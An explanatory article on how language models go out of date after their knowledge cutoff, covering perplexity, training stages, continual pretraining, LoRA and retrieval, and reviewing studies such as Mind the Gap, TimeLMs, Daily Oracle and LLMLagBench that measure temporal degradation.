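# How language models go out of date, and whether to update or retrain them

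## How language models are trained, dated and updated

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of text and can then write, answer questions and follow instructions. The collection has an end date because the developer has to stop gathering text before training on it. After that date, people keep writing, and prices, laws and office-holders change, but the finished model stays the same. It gets worse at predicting newer text, and some of its answers stop being true. Researchers call this decline temporal degradation. *Mind the Gap* (2021) measured it by training models on equal amounts of text from earlier and later periods and testing them all on the same later text.

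A developer whose model is out of date can train it further on recent text, train a new model from scratch, or leave the model unchanged and supply current documents with each question. The differences between these remedies depend on how training works and when it stops.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers split it differently. According to *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's specification page for one of its Claude models, a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words with the current tokenizer and about 750,000 with the older one.

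A language model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example, which has only four candidates, "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training needs no human labels because existing text already contains the next token to check each prediction against.

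The loss for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, compared with about 2.53 if it continues with "that". Training averages these losses over a batch of text, then shifts the weights, the numbers inside the network, slightly in the direction that lowers the average. A model can have from millions to more than a trillion weights. With enough text, the weights come to hold facts as well as grammar, because a model cannot reliably complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* without some trace of the answer.

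Perplexity is the same average loss in another form. For a text of N tokens, where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after seeing all the earlier ones:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ) )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

Many experiments report log-perplexity, which is the average loss before taking the exponential. Differences on that scale look small until they are converted to perplexity. Suppose a model's log-perplexity is 0.15 higher on this year's news than on news from its training period. Its perplexity is then exp(0.15), or about 1.16, times as high, an increase of about 16%. The percentage is the same at any starting level, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 11.6 and a perplexity of 20 becomes 23.2.

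Jurafsky and Martin warn that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if both models use the same tokenizer, because perplexity depends on the number of tokens in the text, which depends on the tokenizer.

### The stages of training

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The collection is mostly web pages, but it also includes books, code, encyclopaedias and academic papers. Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes snapshots of billions of pages. Developers filter out duplicates and poor material before training. Pretraining a large commercial model may take months, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model continues text fluently but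 has not yet been trained to answer questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token loss to examples of instructions paired with good responses. This stage uses much less text than pretraining. The smaller models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, were trained on about 22 trillion tokens in pretraining and 250 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the data for this stage usually consists of code, mathematics and instruction-like text, mixed with general pretraining material.

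Preference training comes next. Each training example is a prompt with two possible replies, one of which a person (or sometimes another model) has marked as better. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks how to embezzle money; the accepted reply declines, and the rejected one starts explaining fake expense reports. Much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from such data. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to score replies as people would, then adjust the language model until its replies score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which omits the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses a single loss that raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

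Each training stage starts from the checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights, that the previous stage produced. A developer who wants to add new text later can either train the base model on it and then repeat the post-training, or train the finished assistant on it directly. The second option changes the weights that the assistant's instruction-following and refusals depend on.

### Release and the knowledge cutoff

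After release, a model uses its weights to produce answers, but ordinary use does not change them. A user can tell a model about yesterday's election and get sensible replies for the rest of the conversation, but as *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) points out, the model loses that information when the session ends.

A developer could keep training a released model, but usually releases a new one instead. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a model identifier never change and that an updated version gets a new identifier. Some older Claude names are aliases for the latest dated version, so software that uses an alias may switch to different weights without any change to its own code. Changes to the surrounding systems, such as safety classifiers and request routing, can also cause small differences in behaviour.

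Providers have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) observes that between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, adversarial safety reviews and integration tests, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, none of these documents still strictly applies. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes updating as something providers do centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, and not after each exchange with a user.

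A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer states as the end of its training data. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives two dates for each recent model: a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", often earlier, up to which the model's knowledge is most complete. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. "Knowledge cutoff" alone can refer to either date. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge cutoff as July 2025, while the comparison table in the Fable 5.1 specification gives it as February 2025. A reader who compares models across pages can therefore be off by five months. A model's actual knowledge may end earlier than either date, at what researchers call its effective cutoff.

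A cutoff date is an imperfect guide to what a model has learned, partly because it limits when the training text was collected but does not show how much of that text covers any given month. Web crawls include many old pages. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that for models trained on a single year's crawl, the year records when the pages were collected rather than when the facts in them arose.

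Even a model released soon after its training cutoff is slightly out of date, and it becomes more so the longer it stays in use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with both cutoffs in June of that year, and has committed not to retire it before 1 September 2027. By then its newest training text will be about fourteen months old. Customers can narrow the gap by switching to a newer model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four current models.

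### Two ways in which a model ages

Part of the decline occurs because the vocabulary, topics, sentence structure and meaning of web text shift over the years. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) stress in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that developers train models on past text, while users often bring text from after the cutoff. For example, a model whose training text ends in 2019 will repeatedly give the word "lockdown" too little probability in a news story from April 2020, because the story is unlike the text it was trained on, even though nothing it learned has become false.

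The other part comes from facts that change or that first arise after the cutoff. When a country elects a new president, a model whose training text names the old one keeps producing the old name. The weights contain nothing about newer facts, such as the result of a later election or the products of a company that did not yet exist. Greater skill at prediction helps little here. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) tested models on facts that changed after the training period, and none could predict the new answers, including a model built to take account of dates.

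These two kinds of ageing overlap, since a new name makes a text harder to predict and an old answer wrong, but they need separate tests. If an article's one new fact takes up only a few tokens, the average loss over the article hardly changes, but the model still gets a question about that fact wrong. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) cites earlier work in which, conversely, large changes in perplexity came with only small changes in how well a model classified texts. The paper also describes separating the effect of time from the effect of changing topics as hardly possible, a problem that affects most measurements in this field.

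### Ways to keep a model current

*Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) divides methods for updating a model into those that train new information into its weights and those that keep the information in outside sources and leave the weights unchanged.

Retraining from scratch means training a new model from random weights on old and new text together, then repeating all the later stages of training. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) calls the price prohibitive for the largest models.

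Continual pretraining, which some papers call continued pretraining, resumes an existing model's next-token training on newer text, as if that text came at the end of the original training data. It changes the existing weights, often all of them. Because it builds on what the model has already learned, it needs far less computing than training from scratch. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) presents this lower computing requirement as the main attraction of continual learning, the wider field that includes continual pretraining. The update can cause forgetting, where the model loses the ability to do or answer something it could before. To limit this, developers often mix older text into the new, which is called replay. An update can also fail because the model lacks plasticity, the ability to learn new material after it has been trained.

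Fine-tuning on single facts works on a much smaller scale, for instance with question-and-answer pairs about recent events. Knowledge editing is narrower still. It alters selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact, ideally without changing its other answers. Both methods change the weights and require someone to decide beforehand which facts need correcting.

Continual pretraining and fine-tuning can each run in a cheaper form called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices in place of all the weights. The weights of a network sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, with k rows and d columns, and adds the product of two thin ones:

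W = W₀ + BA

B has k rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The rank, r, is a small number that the developer chooses. With k and d both at 4,096 and r at 16, the two thin matrices contain 131,072 trainable numbers, against about 16.8 million in the original. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can add BA permanently to W₀, and the merged model then takes no more compute to run than the old one, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reported 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a threefold reduction in memory compared with full fine-tuning. However, a product of two thin matrices can express only a limited range of changes to the full matrix.

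Retrieval adds information to a model's input without changing its weights. A search system finds documents relevant to a question and places their text in the input with it, and the model predicts its answer from both. The operator can add or correct documents at any time without training the model. However, the system has to find the documents again for each new session, and the model still interprets them with the vocabulary and background facts of its training period.

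## How prediction gets worse on newer text

A finished model's perplexity on successive months of text is a poor measure of how out of date it is, because some months are harder to predict than others for any model. A month with longer articles, for instance, can raise the perplexity of an up-to-date model as well as an old one. To separate the effect of the model's age from the difficulty of the text, researchers need to test an up-to-date model on the same text.

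### An old model against an up-to-date control

*Mind the Gap*, by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, set the pattern for this comparison. They trained one model on documents dated up to September 2017 and a control model on an equally large collection, filled by working backwards from the end of 2019 and leaving out the test documents. Both models had the same design and 287 million weights, and were tested on predicting the same 24,000 documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019. The models used different tokenizers, so the paper gives perplexity per word to make the comparison fair.

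The experiment covered two collections of news and one of scientific abstracts:

| Collection | Period | Share of control's training documents from 2018–2019 | Control's perplexity | Old model's perplexity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 2007–2019 | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.34% |
| CustomNews | 1969–2019 | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.04% |
| arXiv abstracts | 1986–2019 | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.90% |

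The difference is largest where the control had the most text from the test period, so these percentages depend on how much recent text the control received as well as on the age of the old model. On WMT news, the old model was 6% worse even though only about one in sixteen of the control's documents came from the test years.

On all three collections the gap widened over the two test years. The researchers also trained eleven models on equal amounts of text, moving the training period back in six-month steps as far as September 2012, and tested them all on the same documents. Perplexity kept rising as the time between the training and test data grew to more than five years. They found the same pattern with earlier test years and with German news, where the old model's perplexity was 15.23% above the control's.

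A larger model did not age more slowly. The researchers trained a larger version of the old model, with 448 million weights, about 60% more than the original. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower overall but rose over time at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the smaller model's. By the end of 2019, the small up-to-date model predicted news better than the large old one. Both models are tiny by current standards, so this result does not show how much size matters for today's largest models.

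### Names and new words

Common nouns, the most frequent class of word, accounted for most of the overall rise in perplexity, but predictions of proper nouns and numbers got worse fastest. The old model did badly on people whose place in the news changed during 2018 and 2019, such as Jair Bolsonaro and Mike Pompeo. Its predictions also got worse faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle.

The researchers also picked out 287 words, including "Novichok" and "Ardern", that were frequent in the test documents but absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. The old model's perplexity on these words was about 110, compared with 22 on all words. It was about 695 the first time one of them appeared in a document, and about 76 the second time if the first mention was still within the text the model could use. The model could then copy the word from its input, even though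 its weights held little about it.

Prediction of names also gets worse on newer Wikipedia articles. In the workshop abstract *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2024) tested DataComp-LM models, a family of open models trained on Common Crawl text from before 2023. The models' "noun-perplexity" was up to 45% higher on Wikipedia articles from 2024 than on articles from before 2023. The full paper, also called *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), defines this measure as perplexity computed only on the tokens that a grammar tool labels as proper nouns.

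The 45% figure is not directly comparable with the 6% to 16% in *Mind the Gap*. It is a maximum, it leaves out the ordinary words that an old model still predicts well, and it compares two sets of articles. The abstract mentions no control model trained on 2024 text. If the newer articles covered more obscure subjects, even an up-to-date model would predict the subjects' names less well, and part of the 45% would not be due to the old model's age.

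### Excess loss on a decade of web text

Thomas and colleagues extended the up-to-date control to every year of three web collections: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). All three come from Common Crawl, but their makers filtered them differently. For each collection, the researchers trained a separate model from scratch on each year's text and tested it on every year. Each model had about 411 million weights and trained on about 8.2 billion tokens, so no year had an advantage in model size or amount of training text.

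If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, the excess loss is:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The second term is the loss of the model trained on text from the test year, which serves as the control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.10 on 2020 text, and the model trained on 2020 text has a loss of 3.00. The excess loss is 0.10, so the older model's perplexity is about 10.5% higher. If text from 2020 were unusually hard to predict, both losses would be higher, and subtracting one from the other would largely remove that effect.

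In all three collections, excess loss was smallest when the training and test text came from neighbouring years, and it grew smoothly, with no sudden jump, as the gap between them widened.

For a given pair of years, the earlier model was also further behind the control on later text than the later model was on earlier text. One likely reason is that a later crawl still contains old pages and new pages about old events, while an earlier crawl cannot cover events that haven't happened yet. In everyday use, models mostly process text newer than their training data, which is the direction with the larger loss.

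Subtracting L(t, t) corrects for test years whose text is harder to predict, but not for training years whose text is worse to learn from. If the 2013 crawl was worse training data, the 2013 model would have a high excess loss on every other year for reasons unrelated to its age. This explanation is less likely for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, because the quality scores they use for filtering were nearly constant across the years.

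Thomas and colleagues also measured how far the text had shifted. By most of their measures, it moved further from its 2013 state almost every year. To compare meaning, they used embeddings, which represent documents as lists of numbers that are closer together when the content is similar. Over the years, the average document in a single collection moved about as far as the 2013 distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, two collections filtered by different methods.

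Some of this change comes from how Common Crawl collects pages. In 2017 it began to include addresses within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct websites doubled that year in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections. For a model trained on 2016 text, a test on 2018 text therefore includes many kinds of site that its training text did not cover. This adds to its excess loss, but it reflects wider crawling rather than a change in how people write, so part of the measured loss may not carry over to the text that users type.

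An automatic detector's estimate of the amount of machine-written text in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC stayed flat until ChatGPT was released in November 2022, then rose sharply. The use of phrases that language models overuse, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. The other shifts began years earlier, so machine-written text cannot explain them all, though it may have sped them up recently.

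These differences affect which training text works best. At each of several cutoff dates, Thomas and colleagues trained one set of models on all the FineWeb text up to that date and another on only the last five years of it. The models trained on recent text usually had lower perplexity on the next year's web pages and biomedical papers. On arXiv papers, neither choice had a clear advantage. The researchers suggest that developers could draw on text less often as it ages, but do not recommend discarding it.

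### From prediction to tasks

Most users want a model to do a job, such as sorting messages or answering a question, and do not care about its perplexity. Several studies of tweets, news and reviews have tested whether performance on such jobs worsens as perplexity does. Many of them used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a system for both finding the right items and avoiding wrong ones.

In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a model on tweets up to the end of 2019 and then updated it every quarter with 4.2 million new ones. They started from RoBERTa, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, and measured pseudo-perplexity, which works like perplexity but hides each token in turn. The version from the first quarter of 2020 scored 4.52 on tweets from that quarter and 5.14 on tweets from the last quarter of 2021. This 13.68% increase, the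 largest in the study, shows only that the model predicted the newer tweets less well.

It also compares two different sets of tweets, which may differ in difficulty. On the same late-2021 tweets, the newest version scored 4.46, so the old version was about 15% worse. But the newest version had trained on about 29 million more tweets. To measure the effect of quantity, Loureiro and colleagues took the version from the third quarter of 2021 and doubled the number of tweets it trained on from that quarter. Its score on fourth-quarter tweets improved from 4.565 to 4.534. Adding the same number of fourth-quarter tweets instead improved the score to 4.463, so about 70% of that improvement came from the date of the new tweets.

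The results on tasks were different. Loureiro and colleagues tested the 2019 version and a version updated to 2021 on TweetEval, a set of seven tweet-sorting tasks that includes detecting hate speech and choosing an emoji. The average score rose from 63.8 to 66.2, but almost all the gain came from irony detection, where the score rose from 48.0 to 64.5. The averages over the other six tasks were nearly the same, at 66.5 and 66.4.

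*Is It Worth the (Environmental) Cost?* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on all twelve versions released up to September 2022, with five random starts for each. Every later version had a lower average than the 2019 one, by 0.2 to 1.0 points, and none did better at irony. The researchers estimated that four updates a year produce about 25 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and concluded that there was very limited evidence that updating justifies these emissions.

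The result is weaker evidence against updating than it looks, because TweetEval's tweets date from 2018 or earlier. The 2019 version was already up to date for them, and news from 2021 could hardly help. Attanasio and colleagues acknowledged this problem and added a test on 3,000 tweets about the 2020 US election, which people had labelled as hateful or not. The version trained on tweets from that same quarter did worst. This test does use text from the model's own period, but it covers one task over about seven weeks, and the researchers suspect that tweets from after the election made the model perform worse.

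### When old labelled examples matter

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) report much larger losses in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model, on labelled examples from one period and compared it on a fixed test set with a model fine-tuned on examples from the test period. As with excess loss, this prevents an easy or difficult test year from distorting the comparison.

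Over five years, the loss ranged from about 1 point of F1 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review to as much as 40 points for predicting whether a US politician who wrote a tweet was a Republican or a Democrat. Luu and colleagues summarise each task by the slope of a line fitted to the losses. The slope was 7.72 points per year for political affiliation but only 0.26 for review ratings, where the losses were widely scattered around the line.

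A review that calls the food delicious usually comes with a good rating in any year, but the link between a political tweet's content and its author's party can change. A politician who attacked the president in 2015 was probably a Republican, and one who did so in 2018 was probably a Democrat, so a model that learned the earlier association would assign the later tweet to the wrong party. The data also contained more than twice as many Republican tweets as Democratic ones in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

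How much prediction worsens on newer text depends more on the task than on the source of the text. On news articles, the slope was 5.46 for identifying the publisher and 0.98 for identifying how an article frames its subject.

Every model in these comparisons started from the same GPT-2 weights, so the labelled examples were the outdated part. Luu and colleagues also tried further pretraining on unlabelled text from the test year before fine-tuning, but this helped little compared with fresh labelled examples. The newer text could not correct an outdated link between tweets and parties, though it may still be useful in other ways.

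Thomas and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with a more recent model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to identify the underlying cause of software vulnerabilities. When they used labelled examples from only the latest year, the model was on average 2.63 percentage points more accurate on the next year's cases than when they used the same number of examples sampled from all earlier years.

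*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* draws a distinction that explains much of the apparent disagreement. A fixed model's score can hold steady over time while a model trained on newer labels does better still. The paper, by Oshin Agarwal and Ani Nenkova, measured both on four tasks in which the right answer does not depend on the date. With RoBERTa as the starting model, the averages were as follows:

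| Task | Text | Change in a fixed model's F1 over time | Gain in F1 from newer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | Tweets, 2014–2019 | +3.2 (not significant) | +1.4 |
| Restoring capital letters | *New York Times*, 1987–2004 | −1.1 (not significant) | +0.4 |
| Positive or negative opinion | Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Section of the newspaper | *New York Times*, 1987–2004 | −3.7 | +5.8 |

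Only the last task shows a statistically significant decline, and performance on opinion detection improved. But newer labels helped on all four tasks. The significance tests used only ten differences per task, so they could easily miss a modest decline.

RoBERTa's pretraining text ran to about 2019, so it overlapped with every test year even when the labelled examples were old. A model with no pretraining, which learned only from the labelled examples, declined significantly on three of the four tasks and lost an average of 6.6 points on finding names. Broad pretraining evidently protects a system against the ageing of its labelled examples, but it is less certain how well it would do so if the pretraining text were equally old. Agarwal and Nenkova point out that GloVe, an older set of word representations whose training text ended before the tweets began, also showed no significant decline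 on finding names. On the other hand, performance on predicting newspaper sections declined even though the pretraining text covered the test years. They conclude that the task matters more than the overlap, and call for experiments that control the dates of the pretraining text.

In *Mind the Gap*, DeepMind researchers trained one model on news up to the end of 2008 and another on news up to the end of 2009. They then gave both models 10,000 questions about articles from 2009, with the relevant article in the input. Both models had an F1 score of 0.47 out of 1. The extra year of training news made no difference because the answers could be copied from the article. When the researchers asked who held a government office without supplying an article, accuracy fell as the training text got older.

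### Easier and harder years

A fixed model's score can rise over time because the test gets easier. RoBERTa fine-tuned on labelled tweets from 2014 scored 67.8 at finding names in tweets from 2018 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019. Versions fine-tuned on labelled tweets from 2015, 2016 and 2017 also gained about ten points between those two test years, which suggests that the 2019 tweets were easier. Even with this gain, the 2014 version was about two points behind a version fine-tuned on labelled tweets from 2018, which scored 80.0 on the 2019 tweets.

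Changes to a platform can have the same effect. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names than earlier ones. Researchers who use 2018 as their only test year could mistake the effect of this change for the effect of time passing.

Current models also do not always do worse on newer text. Thomas and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, without web access or other tools. In one task, which used scientific papers from 2012 to 2025, the models had to work out which paper a passage cites, given the titles and abstracts of the candidates. Both models did worse on later papers. However, both did better on later news in StreamingQA, a set of questions about news from 2007 to 2020.

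Neither trend is clear evidence of temporal degradation. OpenAI published the models' system card in July 2026, when the newest StreamingQA articles were already more than five years old. A rise up to 2020 more likely reflects easier questions or fuller coverage of recent years in the training text. In the citation task, the candidates are the works that the paper cites. If later papers have longer reference lists, that alone would make the task harder, because the models have more candidates to choose from. Separating these causes would take a control, such as an otherwise similar model with a different cutoff. In a related test on Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019, Gemma 3, a Google model with a training cutoff of August 2024, was better at spotting false posts from later years. All of the posts predate the cutoff, so the change cannot be due to text too new for the model.

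Old test scores become a poor guide to how a model will do next year. Thomas and colleagues tested this with 19 open models on 12 dated sets of tasks, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. When they predicted the next year's score from the average of all earlier years, the typical error was 3.1 percentage points. Using only the latest year's score reduced it to 2.0.

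The choice of model can change too. In one task, models assigned arXiv papers to subject categories by title. For each of the 11 years that the researchers tried to predict, Llama-3.1-70B had the best average over all earlier years, but in 10 of those 11 years a version of Qwen3-32B that reasons before it answers did best.

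## How factual answers go out of date, and where a model's knowledge ends

Suppose a country raises a tax allowance in 2023. A model whose training text never mentions the allowance cannot answer a question about it, though it may invent a figure. A model trained only on pages with the old figure will give that figure, usually with no sign of doubt. A model trained on both figures may still give the old one, because the old figure appears in more of its training text. That model needs no new information, and naming the year in the question may be enough to get the right answer.

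Most tests count all of these as wrong answers, so a low score alone does not show which error a model made.

### Questions from each day's news

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built Daily Oracle to track models' accuracy by the date of an event. It has 31,510 questions about news from January 2020 to December 2024. For each day they took six articles from outlets such as CNN and NPR, three at random and three on prominent stories. OpenAI models summarised each article, wrote two yes-or-no and two multiple-choice questions about its new events, and added three wrong options to each multiple-choice question. One question was which streaming service would carry the film *The First Omen* by May 2024.

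The OpenAI models also scored every question on seven criteria, such as whether the answer was unknowable before the article appeared. Dai and colleagues kept only questions that scored at least 13 out of 14. Four people then checked a sample of 60 questions. Their joint verdict matched the automatic one 85% of the time, though their agreement with each other was only fair.

All the questions are phrased as forecasts. If the event falls before a model's cutoff, the model may recall the answer, but otherwise it has to predict it. Scores on later questions therefore depend on forecasting skill as well as knowledge.

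On yes-or-no questions, the average accuracy of eight models fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end, roughly what guessing would give. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, it fell from 58.30% to 51.69%. These are drops of 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points, which the paper's headline figures express as 21.55% and 11.33% of the starting accuracy.

Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B scored only 36.01% on yes-or-no questions from 2024, partly because refusals counted as wrong answers. It declined to answer 14% to 28% of the time when it had no articles to consult.

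For the five models with a known cutoff, Dai and colleagues compared the average yearly change in accuracy before and after that date:

| Model | Cutoff | Yes-or-no, before | Yes-or-no, after | Multiple-choice, before | Multiple-choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.77% | −12.41% | −6.26% | −11.78% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.83% | −1.96% | −4.23% | −18.54% |
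| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.33% | −3.43% | +0.14% | −0.31% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | −1.95% | −6.50% | −2.21% | −1.25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | −1.41% | −3.68% | −4.46% | −4.07% |

The fall was steeper after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons, including both comparisons for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 shows the largest contrast on multiple-choice questions but the reverse pattern on yes-or-no questions. Some of these averages are based on little data. Gemma's cutoff, for instance, left only about five months of later questions.

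Accuracy also fell well before the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.21% on yes-or-no questions from 2020 and 74.38% on those from 2023, although its training data ran into 2024. Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for all the models, whatever their cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains more text about the period before then, and because many websites later blocked web crawlers. The questions could also have become harder. These explanations are difficult to separate without an up-to-date control model.

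Giving the models articles often raised accuracy but did not stop the decline. In one condition, a keyword search picked the five articles that best matched each question. The search covered only articles published before the event and, in some runs, before an earlier fixed date. Mixtral did better the more recent the articles were. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own cutoff than with none at all.

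In another condition, the models received the article that each question came from. Accuracy then approached 90%, but for most models it was still lower on questions from later articles. Dai and colleagues attribute this decline to outdated representations of language in the weights, and conclude that models need further pretraining as well as retrieval.

The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. In *Mind the Gap*, training on an extra year of news made no difference once the models had the relevant article, but the two models compared were only a year apart. Dai and colleagues also switched to newer OpenAI models to write the last three months of questions, which may have changed how hard the questions were.

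### Claims from before and after a cutoff

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shows a larger drop in *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which asked seven language models to judge whether claims were true or false and allowed "unknown" as an answer. GPT-4o scored 70.07 on claims from before 2024 and 48.74 on claims from 2025 onwards. These are F1 scores averaged over true and false claims, although the paper's text calls them accuracy. GPT-4o's share of "unknown" answers rose from 7.53% to 29.00%. On a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, it fell from 0.405 to −0.022.

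Part of the 21-point drop may be because the 2025 set contains harder types of claim, not just newer ones. The full collection of about 6,000 claims combines general knowledge, such as the most common human eye colour, with rumours and reports of news events. Many of the general claims come from datasets published before 2025, so the 2025 set probably consists mostly of rumours and events, though the paper's main text does not give the proportions. On event claims of all dates, GPT-4o scored 49.01 and answered "unknown" 32.20% of the time, almost the same as on the 2025 claims.

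A comparison between models suggests that a model's age matters too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in 2025, was about 3 points ahead of GPT-4o on the older claims and about 16 points ahead on the newer ones. Both models judged the same claims, so the difficulty of the newer claims cannot by itself explain why the gap widened. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also be better at difficult claims.

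With web search, GPT-4o's score on the whole collection rose from 64.50 to 83.83. To save money, Yang and colleagues repeated the test only on claims that the model had misjudged. Search could therefore correct errors but not introduce new ones, so the gain is probably an overestimate.

### Dating a model by what it can answer

A test of where a model's knowledge ends needs questions that the model cannot answer by guessing or reasoning. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected 1,713 such questions for *LLMLagBench*, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. They sampled about 80,000 news items, had a DeepSeek model draft about 8,400 questions, and checked the drafts by hand. They accepted a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024, but rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo.

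Each model had instructions to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. The DeepSeek model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human graders.

An algorithm called PELT searched the grades, in date order, for changepoints, which are dates at which the average shifts abruptly. PELT chooses the breaks that minimise the sum of the variation within each segment and a penalty for each extra break. The penalty stops it from treating ordinary variation between weeks as a change.

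The results often differ from the stated cutoff, and from the date that a model gives when a user asks for its cutoff:

| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff given by model | Detected changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
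| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues list a stated cutoff for 23 of their 35 models. In 17 of these, the last changepoint came one month to more than a year before the stated date. A model's own account of its cutoff is even less reliable. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave a date two years before its detected changepoint.

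Grok-4 comes closest to a sharp cutoff. Its average grade was about 1.7 until late 2024, when its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77.0%. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade fell in two steps, from 1.25 before February 2023 to 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a two-step fall may come from separate stages of training, such as an initial pretraining run followed by a more limited update.

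The dates in their results give reason to doubt this. At least eleven models from nine developers have a changepoint on 19 or 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that nine developers all ended a stage of training at the same time. The questions may have become harder then, or the web text available to all the developers may cover later events less well. Grok-4's average did not drop at that point, so the later questions were still answerable.

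Refusals also make it harder to date the end of a model's knowledge, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about recent events even if its pretraining text covered them. Other models have the opposite problem and keep answering questions about events after their knowledge ends. After its changepoint, the smallest Gemma 3 model in the test, with 4 billion weights, refused only 12.6% of questions, while the version with 27 billion refused 46.1%. The smaller model's average grade over that period was 0.14, so most of its answers were wrong.

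A single cutoff date cannot describe a gradual decline in a model's knowledge. Anthropic comes closer by giving separate dates for training data and reliable knowledge, but almost all the stated cutoffs that Pęzik and colleagues collected are single dates, and they found no stated cutoff for 12 models.

### The effective cutoff of a source

A model's knowledge can also end at different dates for different sources. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model matches most closely. For example, a model with a stated cutoff in 2023 might most closely match Wikipedia as it was in 2019.

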